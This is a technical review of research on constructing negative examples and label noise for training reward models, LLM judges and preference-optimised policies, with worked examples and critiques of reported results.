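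Wang and colleagues check the labels against the judge's own verdicts. For each of 20,582 prompts, the judge generates 15 judgments, or about 309,000 per round of training. The researchers keep one that agrees with the intended label and discard the pair if none does. This filter is lenient towards wrong labels. Suppose a "negative" is actually the better answer, and the judge picks it in 90% of its samples. The chance that at least one of 15 independent samples still agrees with the wrong label is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, so the pair would usually stay in the training set, along with an argument for the wrong verdict. The filter also removes correctly labelled pairs that are too difficult for the judge.

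After five rounds, each starting again from the original Llama model, the judge scored 88.3 on RewardBench. The same model scored 87.0 after four rounds on human preference labels. The judge improved most on Chat Hard, where its score rose from 58.9 to 84.2. That category includes pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark where many of the wrong answers address a different instruction, as the judge's training negatives did. The score on reasoning rose only from 78.5 to 81.0, although all the training prompts came from a reasoning category. Agreement with human verdicts on another benchmark, MT-Bench, rose from 77.8% to 78.9%.

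Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, adapted one of LLMBar's own methods to counter known biases of LLM judges. They had identified six such biases. Judges preferred

- longer answers
- answers with concrete details such as citations and figures
- invented content when the user forgot to attach a text
- continuations of the user's text
- answers to a question embedded in that text
- familiar facts over what the user asked for

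In one version, GPT-4 writes a modified instruction and answers it, and that answer becomes the negative example for the original instruction. The chosen response comes from a weaker model or an existing dataset. The negative is therefore more polished, and the judge has to ignore polish to pick the right response. GPT-4 also checks that the two instructions really differ.

### Planting errors

The other part of OffsetBias consists of answers with deliberate errors. Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that exploited a particular bias, but had trouble getting the difficulty right. Asking for a type of error worked better. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote answers that contained a false fact, were incomplete, added irrelevant material, left out something necessary or departed from the instruction. GPT-4 then checked that each answer was wrong.

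A last filter discarded every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on human preferences got right. Together the checks removed about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504, so each usable pair took about two and a half attempts. Because a mislabelled pair looks difficult, this filter also keeps good answers wrongly marked as bad. Only GPT-4's check protects against this, and GPT-4 wrote 88% of the negatives itself.

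For the train question, this procedure might produce "According to the official timetable, the 14:10 service has a journey time of 95 minutes and arrives at 15:35." After enough such examples, a grader could learn to penalize official-sounding detail that the user never supplied. It could also learn to reject GPT-4's style, since weaker models and existing datasets supplied the chosen answers. Park and colleagues reduced this risk by mixing their pairs with 268,000 human preference pairs, so the new pairs made up about 3% of the total. The resulting judge did better than one trained on the human pairs alone in every category of the three benchmarks they used. Some of its largest gains were on LLMBar subsets, including the one whose construction method they had borrowed.

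Another way to make a wrong answer is to change a correct one slightly. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) needed plausible wrong answers to mathematics problems, though they used them to label reasoning steps and not as responses for a grader to reject. They sampled wrong answers from a model and, when the model kept getting easy problems right, changed an operator or a sign. Their prompt also suggested shifting a number by 1, 2 or 10%. On the train question, changing plus to minus gives 12:35, which a grader can reject because the train would arrive before it left. Adding one minute gives 15:46, which cannot be right because the departure time and the journey time are both multiples of five minutes. A grader has no such shortcut for rejecting a sampled mistake like 15:35.

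Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, used both kinds of edit to build Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs for testing graders, not training them. Each response is a trajectory, the full record of an agent's messages, its calls to software tools and the tools' outputs. About 70% of the trajectories are unedited runs by various models. Another 8% come from fixed rules that, for example, drop a constraint, swap one entity for another, introduce a budget error or make the agent repeat a failed call. The remaining 22% are minimal edits, in which a language model changes one thing in the agent's text in a top-scoring trajectory and leaves the tool calls and outputs as they were.

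Swapping a constraint in the train answer could give "14:10 plus 85 minutes is 15:35." The sum is correct, but the question gives 95 minutes, so a grader can reject the answer just by noticing that 85 isn't in the question. A minimal edit might keep the working and change the conclusion: "14:10 plus an hour is 15:10, and another 35 minutes makes 15:45. The train arrives at 15:35." This answer is almost identical to the right one, but its last two times disagree. The grader can detect the edit by comparing them, so it may learn to check for consistency instead of correctness, and would then pass an answer that carries the same mistake through from the start.

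Wang and colleagues use several checks. They discard edits that alter the user's request, clash with the tool outputs in an unintended way, or leave telltale differences in length or format. Three LLM judges score each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median counts. If the scores differ by two points or more, or the judges disagree about a critical fault, a second review follows, and the team discards cases that remain unclear. A separate judgment then compares the two trajectories directly. The number of judge calls is roughly

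S · N · J + S · P · K

where S is the number of tasks, N the candidates per task, J the judges on the panel, P the pairs per task and K the judges in the final comparison. With 10 candidates, 3 judges, 4 pairs and 1 final judge, each task needs 34 calls. The minimal edits themselves are cheap, since nobody has to run the agent again.

People also audited 291 of the pairs. Two annotators independently chose the better trajectory, and their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for safety refusals. These figures don't measure agreement with the panel's labels. The models that wrote the trajectories were different from the judges, but GPT-5 made the minimal edits and a related model, GPT-5.1, was one of the judges.

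The attempt to remove giveaways mostly worked for length. In the group about irrelevant or missing tools, chosen and rejected trajectories average 1,363 and 1,358 tokens (word fragments). In the 51 safety pairs, however, the rejected trajectories are nearly twice as long as the chosen ones, at 2,233 tokens against 1,219. Even so, the reward models that give only a score did little better than chance on the safety pairs, with accuracies of 49% to 59%.

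Plan-RewardBench also tested some graders released after the 2024 judges. RM-R1, M-Prometheus and the Reward Reasoning Model, all from 2025, write a critique as well as a choice, and they scored between 65.0% and 66.5%. The better version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 reward model, scored 66.5%, while FsfairX, which Park and colleagues used as the base for their reward model, scored 61.7%. Qwen-Plus, a general-purpose language model, scored highest, at 70.0%, but it may have had an advantage because a version of it wrote some of the trajectories. The headline result for Self-Taught Evaluators came from RewardBench, which has a successor, RewardBench 2.

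Accuracy on these constructed pairs seems to carry over to unedited responses. On a separate tool-use benchmark, Wang and colleagues let five graders choose among four attempts by the same agent. Taking the first attempt scored 48.7. Letting Qwen-Plus choose raised the score to 55.1, while a Llama judge that had been close to chance on Plan-RewardBench raised it only to 49.4.

### Changing the question and keeping the answer

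A developer can also turn a good response into a negative by changing the prompt. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) did this for reward models that use video to score a robot's progress on a task from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Negatives are scarce in large robot datasets, which consist mainly of successful demonstrations, so the team made them in two ways.

In counterfactual relabelling, a model describes a video, and a language model proposes other instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a low score for "clean the pot". In negative clipping, the instruction stays the same but the video ends early. A developer might cut off a written answer in the same way.

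Both methods can mislabel examples. An invented instruction may happen to fit the video, and a video clipped late may already show the finished task. A vision-language model checks each example against the scoring rubric and rejects those that don't match it. A person also confirmed every label in the test set. Lee and colleagues describe the process as too slow to run during reinforcement learning, so they use it once, offline, to train a reward model that can score a video in a single pass.

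In the train question, relabelling keeps the answer "15:45" but changes the departure time in the prompt from 14:10 to 14:20. If the answer includes its working, a grader can see that 14:10 does not match the prompt. If the answer is only the time, it contains no such cue, because the same text is right for one prompt and wrong for the other. A grader that learns from single responses could still use the new prompt as a cue, because invented instructions may read differently from the originals. Lee and colleagues had a model correct the spelling and grammar of the original instructions, which removes one such difference. Clipping would instead shorten the answer to "14:10 plus an hour is 15:10", which a grader can reject because it never states an arrival time.

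In RoboReward, Lee and colleagues tested how different negatives affect the grader. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of training data and measured its mean absolute error, the average distance between its score and the right one. All the mixtures included RoboArena, a collection of real successes and failures from a single type of robot. The first row shows the same model before this training.

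| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| No RoboReward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus relabelled negatives | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus relabelled and clipped negatives | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without the added negatives made the model much worse on the whole benchmark than no training at all. This is probably because every demonstration from the other robots had the top score, so the model could learn to give a high score to any video that didn't look like RoboArena. Adding relabelled negatives brought the error back to about its level before training, and it fell clearly below that level only when clipped negatives were added too.

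Lee and colleagues conclude that a general reward model needs negatives from many settings. The results support this, but most of the benchmark outside RoboArena was made by the same relabelling and clipping process as the training data, so the model may have improved partly by learning to recognise negatives made this way. On RoboArena's real failures, the added negatives made almost no difference, perhaps because the training data already contained real failures from that robot. Testing on real failures from the other robots would help distinguish these explanations. Lee and colleagues also didn't train a model with clipped negatives alone, and removing negatives made the training set smaller, so the table doesn't show whether relabelling or clipping contributes more per example.

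A separate experiment, which did not vary the negatives, used the 8-billion-parameter version trained on the full mixture as the reward for a real robot arm. The policy's success rate rose from 5% to 50% on one task and from 10% to 80% on another.

### The procedures compared

No experiment has compared all of these procedures on one grader, so the ratings below are estimates based on the evidence above. Difficulty here means how hard it is to reject the negative without doing the task.

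| Procedure | Typical difficulty | Risk of mislabelling | Likely giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of many samples | Low with many samples, higher with few | Low with many samples and a good base grader, high with two | Gross faults, such as no answer at all |
| Contrasting prompt | Low to medium | High, since nobody checks the pairs | Tone and vocabulary that the negative prompt brings out |
| Good answer to a modified instruction | Medium | Medium, if the two instructions mean nearly the same | Mismatch with the question |
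| Deliberate error aimed at judge biases | High | Medium, and a difficulty filter keeps the mislabelled pairs | The writer's style, or unsupported detail |
| Rule-based corruption | Low to medium | Low when the rule breaks a clear requirement | Impossible values, or numbers missing from the prompt |
| Minimal edit of a top answer | High | Medium, since the edit may not matter | Contradiction between the edited and unedited parts |
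| Changed instruction, same response | Medium to high | Medium, since the response may still fit | Details from the old instruction, or unusual wording in the new one |
| Clipped response | Low to medium | Low for early cuts, higher for late ones | Missing ending |

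## When do near-miss negatives help?

A negative that is hard to reject without doing the task is usually also hard to label. Near misses therefore work best when answers can be checked without a grader, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem. Most of the evidence for them comes from studies that train policies. Only one of the studies below trains a conventional grader, and it doesn't compare near misses with an equal number of easier negatives.

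One argument for near-miss negatives is that they remove easy cues, such as whether a response to the train question gives a time at all. The other is that their gradient weight stays high for longer. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) applies this second argument to DPO: a trivially bad rejected response soon reaches a wide implicit margin, after which the pair contributes little to the gradient.

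Neither argument guarantees that near-miss negatives will produce a better grader. Xie and colleagues showed that training on two nearly identical responses can produce a small update even at full gradient weight. The weight is also just as large when the label is wrong.

### Ranking answers and training policies

Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* that one negative could improve accuracy ten times as much as one positive during a short phase of training. They trained two small add-ons for the language model Mistral 7B on school science questions from the ARC benchmark, one with right answers and the other with wrong answers. To choose among the options in a test question, the system scores each option by its log-probability under the first add-on minus its log-probability under the second, and picks the highest. This score is again the log ratio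 of chosen to rejected responses, but built directly instead of learned from pairs. The system cannot easily write text, so it is closer to a grader than to a policy.

Mistral 7B answered 60.0% of the test questions correctly before training and 66.3% after training on 6,615 right answers. Adding the same number of wrong answers raised its score to 81.2%. Most of the gain came early. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the right answers added less than one point on average. The factor of ten applies only to this phase, between about 64 and 256 examples. Hamdan and Yuret argue that so few wrong answers cannot have taught the model much new science, so the training must have brought out knowledge it already had.

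The experiment also varied the difficulty of the wrong answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a near miss was another option from the same question ("salt water"), and an unrelated negative was the end of a sentence about playing the piano. The unrelated text still raised accuracy to about 70%, so near misses account for roughly 11 of the 15 points gained over training on right answers alone. Some of those 11 points may have little to do with science, because the near misses in training and the wrong options in the test come from the same exams, and the second add-on could partly have learned how examiners write wrong options.

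Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, varied difficulty for a real policy. They took the idea from search engines, whose developers train them on documents that look relevant but aren't. Their policy was Mathstral 7B, a mathematics model, which they trained on GSM8K with repeated rounds of DPO. The chosen response was always a correct solution. The rejected response came from one of four sources, listed here from easiest to hardest:

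- a random response unrelated to the problem
- a response to a related problem
- a wrong solution sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random
- a wrong solution sampled at a lower temperature

The trained policy did better on the test problems as the negatives got harder. GSM8K includes the correct answers, so few of these negatives can have been mislabeled, even at the hardest level.

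In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on general instructions and used a reward model to rank the responses. Lowering the temperature helped until about 1, but below that the policy got worse. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the responses. Mislabelling could produce the same pattern, because a reward model makes more mistakes when ranking responses that are almost alike.

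Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to write near misses, using GRPO with the usual reward reversed. A response in the wrong format receives −1. A right answer receives only a small bonus for coherent reasoning. A wrong answer in the proper format receives 1, the same coherence bonus, and another bonus that grows with its reward-model score. The model therefore learns to write solutions that look right but end in a wrong answer, which Di and colleagues call Plausible Negative Samples. In one example, the reward model gave such a solution 3.34, a correct solution 3.21, and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13.

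Di and colleagues then used DPO on three policies that had already been through reinforcement learning (RL). They paired each policy's own correct solutions with different kinds of negative and tested the results on seven benchmarks. The averages in the paper are too low, because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight. These are the corrected averages:

| Policy | RL only | RL, then ordinary wrong solutions | RL, then negatives from a model trained with an LLM judge | RL, then Plausible Negative Samples |
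|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.06 | 44.41 | 44.21 | 45.59 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.73 | 32.32 | 36.55 | 37.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.03 | 27.44 | 25.67 | 28.31 |

The plausible negatives did best for all three policies, but they added only 0.3 to 0.6 points over RL alone. The paper's headline gain of 2.03 points over "RL-trained models" matches the gap to a different baseline, a policy trained with RL and then trained to imitate wrong solutions. The larger Qwen policy's gain was also uneven across benchmarks. Its score rose by 4.8 points on ARC and 3.7 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, but fell by 3.5 on the science benchmark GPQA. An average gain of half a point could well be due to chance. The two alternative kinds of negative had a more consistent effect, leaving every policy worse than RL alone.

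A further experiment supports the idea that plausibility matters. Di and colleagues trained the larger Qwen policy on the negatives without any RL beforehand, and its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.3 to 34.5. When they removed the reward model's bonus, so that the negatives no longer had to look convincing, the average fell to 32.3, below the untrained policy. They used the negatives only to train policies and did not try retraining a reward model on them, which seems an obvious next step when the reward model scores a wrong solution above a correct one.

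Near misses could improve how well a policy ranks responses without improving what it writes. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) give some evidence of this in *HPS* (Hard Preference Sampling). They generated 100 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each training step, they sampled one rejected response with a probability proportional to exp(γ · score). They raised γ from −5 to 5 during training, which shifts the emphasis from easy negatives to hard ones. A response that scores one point higher than another is about 148 times less likely to be sampled at the start and about 148 times more likely at the end. The baseline was ordinary DPO, which paired the best response with the worst.

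On the HH-RLHF preference data, the policy's average implicit margin (before multiplying by β) rose from 0.35 with ordinary DPO to 2.72 with hard sampling. Two automatic measures of response quality hardly changed. A separate reward model scored the new policy's responses at 0.430, compared with 0.431 for the baseline, and their word overlap with the preferred answers was about the same. However, Qwen2.5 72B preferred the new policy's responses in 58.7% of comparisons and the baseline's in 13.6%, and 20 people who rated answers to 30 prompts gave the new policy 3.93 out of 5 and the baseline 3.82.

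The wider average margin is only limited evidence of better ranking, because a few very wide margins can raise the average without putting more pairs in the right order. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin rose only from −5.44 to −5.36, so the policy's implicit reward was still higher for the rejected responses on average.

The prompt also affects how difficult the negatives are. If a user asks when a train arrives but leaves out the departure time, even a good model can produce only poor responses. Lee and colleagues found that clear instructions in UltraFeedback improved both the best and the worst of several sampled responses. So they had GPT-4o rewrite an instruction, up to three times, whenever either of two sampled responses scored below a threshold, and then built new preference pairs.

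Training Llama 3 8B with DPO on the new pairs instead of the original ones raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 11.9% to 18.8%. For Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 13.0% to 14.6%, although two of its scores on other benchmarks fell slightly. Discarding the weak instructions instead of rewriting them made the Llama policy worse than leaving them in. The gain fits the argument about gradient weight but cannot confirm it, because the rewriting improved the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. Lee and colleagues also assume that scores from an outside reward model follow the policy's implicit rewards, but Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two on the same dataset.

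### A grader trained on steps that come too early

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an existing grader that scores each step of a mathematical solution. On PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in reasoning steps, it accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of the right ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this leniency partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of solutions with a human label on every step, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. A grader trained on individual steps therefore sees far more positives than negatives.

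Their method, PRISM, trains the grader on pairs of next steps that follow the same beginning, with the Bradley-Terry loss. The existing labels yielded about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took a later step from the same solution and used it as a wrong next step, which brought the total to about 220,000 without any new human labels. They call this temporal lookahead. Suppose a solution to the train question has these steps:

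1. 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes.
2. 14:10 plus an hour is 15:10.
3. 15:10 plus 35 minutes is 15:45.

After step 1, the positive is step 2 and the negative is step 3. Step 3 is true and relevant, but nothing has yet established that the traveller has reached 15:10.

Agrawal and colleagues considered three other sources of negatives. They rejected steps from other problems as too easy because they are unrelated to the context. Altering a correct step can leave superficial traces that a grader may exploit. Having a model generate deceptive steps requires extra computation, and then filtering or human checks. These concerns are reasonable, but no experiment in the paper compares the four sources.

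Later steps also contain giveaways. A grader can reject step 3 without checking the arithmetic, because "15:10" does not appear in anything before it. It could also learn to reject valid shortcuts, such as going straight from step 1 to "so the train arrives at 15:45".

The ablations vary the loss, the amount of data and the order of training:

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | PRMBench score |
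|---|---|---|---|
| Starting grader | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| 12,000 pairs from existing labels | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| The same pairs, easy ones first | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| 132,000 pairs' worth of data including later steps, single-step loss | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| 132,000 pairs including later steps, easy ones first (PRISM) | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

The extra data had little effect with a loss that treats each step separately and a much larger effect with the pairwise loss. But PRISM also had 11 times as many pairs as the version without later steps. The table doesn't include a version with the same number of random negatives added, which would be a fair test of near misses.

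Before training, Agrawal and colleagues discard every pair that the grader ranks the wrong way round, because they consider such pairs too difficult to learn from reliably. They train only on pairs with a margin of at least 0.1, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1. Of the 132,000 pairs that remain, 75,000 have a margin above 0.5, so most of PRISM's "hard negatives" are easy by the third meaning of "difficult", the margin under the current grader. The discarded pairs include the grader's mistakes that most need correcting, along with any mislabelled ones.

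Training a grader in stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, gives the most direct evidence on the effect of difficulty. In one version, the first stage used pairs with margins above 0.7, and the grader then accepted 65.6% of wrong steps. Three further stages with steadily smaller margins reduced this to 62.4%, 56.6% and 49.0%, so the largest drop came with the hardest pairs. However, each stage also added more training, so difficulty may not explain the whole drop. The share of correct steps rejected also rose, from 5.4% to 11.0%.

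PRMBench contains about six times as many right steps as wrong ones, so this trade is less favourable than it looks in percentages. The paper's figures imply that PRISM catches roughly 2,900 more wrong steps than the starting grader but also rejects roughly 6,500 more right ones. Agrawal and colleagues defend the trade with a theorem about best-of-n selection by a grader that only passes or fails each candidate. As the number of candidates grows, false rejections only delay finding a correct answer, while false acceptances limit how accurate the selection can become.

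The first half of that theorem holds only for a grader with no false acceptances at all. In general, the ceiling is the share of correct answers among those that the grader passes:

ceiling = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

In this formula, p is the share of candidates that are correct, a is the false acceptance rate and b is the false rejection rate. If half the candidates are correct and a grader of whole answers has the error rates in the table, PRISM raises the ceiling from the starting grader's 58% to 65%. The ceiling would be 68% if PRISM had reduced false acceptances to the same level without rejecting any correct answers, so its false rejections eliminate nearly a third of the possible gain.

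The improvement is also narrower than the overall score suggests. Of PRMBench's three families of errors, PRISM's score on simplicity, which covers redundant steps and circular reasoning, rose from 52.1 to 59.7 during the last stage of training. Its score on soundness, which covers false and contradictory statements, stayed at 71.0. On ProcessBench, where the grader has to find the first wrong step in a solution, the combined score for faulty and correct solutions barely changed on two sets of problems (81.8 to 82.4 and 77.2 to 77.0) and fell on the two harder sets (66.1 to 64.8 and 66.7 to 64.8).

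PRISM worked better as a reward than the starting grader did. Agrawal and colleagues trained a small Qwen policy with GRPO, once with each grader. The policy trained with PRISM scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for the one trained with the starting grader, and 15.8% on the MATH-500 problems, compared with 14.2%. It scored slightly lower on two of the other four benchmarks. These results suggest that a stricter grader can help a policy even when the grader makes more mistakes overall, at least on problems as easy as those in GSM8K.

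### When the label is wrong

People and graders most often get a pair the wrong way round when its two responses are close in quality, which is exactly the kind of pair that near misses produce. The effect on a reward model follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose that a share e of otherwise similar pairs have their labels reversed, and that the grader cannot tell which ones. If m is the margin in favour of the truly better response, the average loss is

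−(1 − e) · log σ(m) − e · log σ(−m)

The slope of this loss is e − σ(−m). It is zero when σ(−m) = e, which gives the best margin:

m = ln[(1 − e)/e]

The best margin is 2.94 when 5% of the labels are reversed and 0.85 when 30% are. At the best margin, the gradients from the correct and reversed pairs cancel out. With 30% reversed, the correct 70% of pairs each have a gradient weight of 0.3, and the reversed 30% each have a weight of 0.7.

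A reward gap of 0.85 still ranks the better response first, so random label errors do limited harm to best-of-n selection if there are enough training pairs. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap. When the penalty for drifting from the original policy has a weight of 1, full training multiplies the odds of writing the better response rather than the worse one by 19 for a gap of 2.94, but only by 2.3 for a gap of 0.85.

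The slope also shows how much label error near misses can have before they lose their advantage over weak negatives. The average push towards a wider margin is σ(−m) − e, where σ(−m) is the gradient weight at margin m and e is the share of reversed labels. Suppose near misses have a margin of 0 and 30% reversed labels, while weak negatives have only 5% reversed. The average push is then 0.20 for near misses. It is larger for weak negatives until their margin passes 1.1, and falls to 0.07 at a margin of 2. This comparison covers only the strength of the push, not what the grader learns from it.

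An experiment by Di and colleagues shows how much reversed labels can damage a policy. They removed the requirement that negatives end in a wrong answer, so the model that wrote them was rewarded for plausible solutions whether or not they were correct. Training on these negatives lowered the Qwen policy's average on the mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 to 27.0, while training on negatives that were properly wrong raised it to 34.5. Mislabelled near misses therefore lowered the average about five times as much as correctly labelled ones raised it, although Di and colleagues do not say what share of the negatives were in fact correct.

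Reversed labels may also explain why Pang and colleagues' policies did worse on pairs with close ratings, and why Pace and colleagues' reward model did worse with only two samples per prompt. Neither experiment directly measured what share of labels were reversed, so other differences between close and distant pairs may have contributed.

The formula assumes that errors are random, but many are not. Suppose a program marks answers to the train question by looking for "15:45", and a developer uses every answer that fails as a negative. The program may be wrong about only 2% of all answers, but if most of those say "a quarter to four", nearly every answer with that wording has a reversed label. The grader learns to reject the wording, and more pairs from the same program reinforce the mistake, even though the error rate over the whole dataset is low. A random audit of 100 pairs would contain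 only about two of these answers, so a developer has to check the near misses separately and by type.

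## When do deliberately weak negatives work?

A developer who cannot check near misses can pair an ordinary response with a clearly worse one, such as a smaller model's answer to the same prompt. Labeling these pairs takes almost no effort, and the labels are usually right. Several groups have found that DPO on such pairs improves a policy, even when the chosen responses are no better than the policy's own. There is less evidence on graders, and it is less encouraging.

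### A small model against a smaller one

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a policy can learn from two poor responses as long as one is better than the other. They call the difference in quality the delta. Write μ(x, y) for the quality of response y to prompt x. According to the hypothesis, there are natural preference pairs with μ(x, chosen) > μ(x, rejected) that meet two conditions:

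- The chosen response is no better than what the policy can already write, so training the policy to imitate it does harm or at best nothing.
- Preference training on the pair still makes the policy better than the chosen response.

The hypothesis claims only that such pairs exist, so it does not predict which pairs will work.

Geng and colleagues ran their main test on an 8-billion-parameter intermediate version of Tülu 3, an openly documented model. This version had already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. For about 265,000 prompts, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one, and nobody graded either. They compared these pairs with Tülu 3's own preference data, for which much larger models wrote responses and GPT-4o rated them. The ratings alone cost about $10,000. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

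| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Policy's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data | Various larger models | 63.0 |

The best cheap dataset matched the expensive one. The policy improved even when the chosen responses came from Qwen 1.5B, which scored 11.4 points below it.

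The averages hide some large differences between the models. Qwen 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH problems and the untrained policy only 31.2, so the policy's rise to 42.6 may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. GSM8K is better evidence for the hypothesis, because the policy's score rose there from 76.0 to 81.5 with the Llama pairs, although Llama 3B scored only 75.7.

Two smaller experiments support the claim that models learn from the difference between the responses. Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response by a model near or above the level of Llama 3.2 3B. Training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. They also trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, which raised its average to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs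 lowered it to 63.2. These gains are small, but the direction of the preference mattered.

Model size is a rough guide to quality. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave the policy an average score of 62.9, no better than before. A larger model can also be worse on a particular quality. Training on the Qwen 3B pairs lowered the policy's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so on this measure the rejected responses came from the better model. This doesn't fully explain the drop, because the Llama pairs also lowered the policy's resistance, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B. Tülu 3's own data lowered it to 79.1, and Geng and colleagues suspect the cause is the prompts that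 all these datasets share.

### How wide the gap should be

Geng and colleagues then built a dataset from every pair of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each pair, the larger model wrote the chosen response. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave an average quality gap for each of the 21 pairs. The policy's gain grew with this gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also stopped helping much once they were about as good as the policy's own.

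Two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The gaps were small, and both responses became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this likelihood displacement is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because the policy then learns to avoid good answers. A 32B model's response may be a suitable negative for a stronger policy, but the 8B policy here should have been learning to write such responses.

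The quality gap between chosen and rejected responses can also be too wide. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from four policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters and scored them with a reward model. They then used DPO to train each policy on its own highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. As the number of samples per prompt rose from 5 to 200, the chosen responses improved, but the policies' win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or fell.

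To find out which responses caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues took 200 samples per prompt and picked seven: those with the highest and lowest rewards, and those closest to the mean reward and to one and two standard deviations either side of it. They trained four policies on each of the 21 possible pairs, giving 84 models. The best rejected response was usually the one two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing it with the response two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points better than pairing the highest with the lowest. Very narrow gaps did much worse, with a win rate of only 34.6% when the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean.

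The highest-lowest pairs had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of possible overfitting. The gradient weight of such pairs also shrinks early in training. The lowest of 200 samples is likely to be an unusual failure. If a policy answers the train question with a page of repeated digits once in 200 attempts, training it to avoid that can improve only a few of its answers.

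Xiao and colleagues recommend using the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. With this method, three of the four policies kept improving up to 200 samples, and the fourth declined slightly after 100. With 400 samples, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% with pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring samples overall. But an earlier group had reported 48.2% for the same model with five samples per prompt, so the extra sampling may have helped very little.

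The lowest-reward response of five is described as a stand-in for the response two standard deviations below the mean. But if rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 is 2.7 below. The experiments therefore support using a moderately bad response, but they don't support any exact distance below the mean.

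### Weak pairs for reasoning

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak pairs also work for long mathematical reasoning, where a policy could in principle learn from verified answers. Their policy was Nemotron 8B, a model already trained to reason. One dataset paired correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, with its incorrect ones. The other paired solutions by s1-7B with solutions by the smaller s1-3B, without checking any answers. DPO on either dataset improved the policy by a similar amount, but imitating the s1-7B solutions made it worse.

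They then kept s1-3B as the source of the rejected solutions and used stronger and stronger models for the chosen ones. The policy's mathematics scores hardly changed, but it improved steadily on science and programming questions, which were not in the training data. An LLM judge also found a growing difference in quality between the chosen and rejected solutions. When it rated how well each step followed from the last on a scale from 1 to 5, the chosen solutions scored 0.96 higher when s1-7B wrote them and 2.08 higher when a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model did. Lee and colleagues credit the wider gap for the improvement. But the chosen solutions themselves were also getting better, and the experiment cannot show whether the improvement came from that or from the gap.

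Another experiment gives reason to doubt that the policy was learning which answers are right. Lee and colleagues took a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's solutions to 3,500 problems and built four datasets, one for each combination of correct and incorrect answers in the preferred and rejected positions. The policy scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards, depending on the dataset. The usual arrangement, correct over incorrect, did best, but the policy improved even when it was trained to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones.

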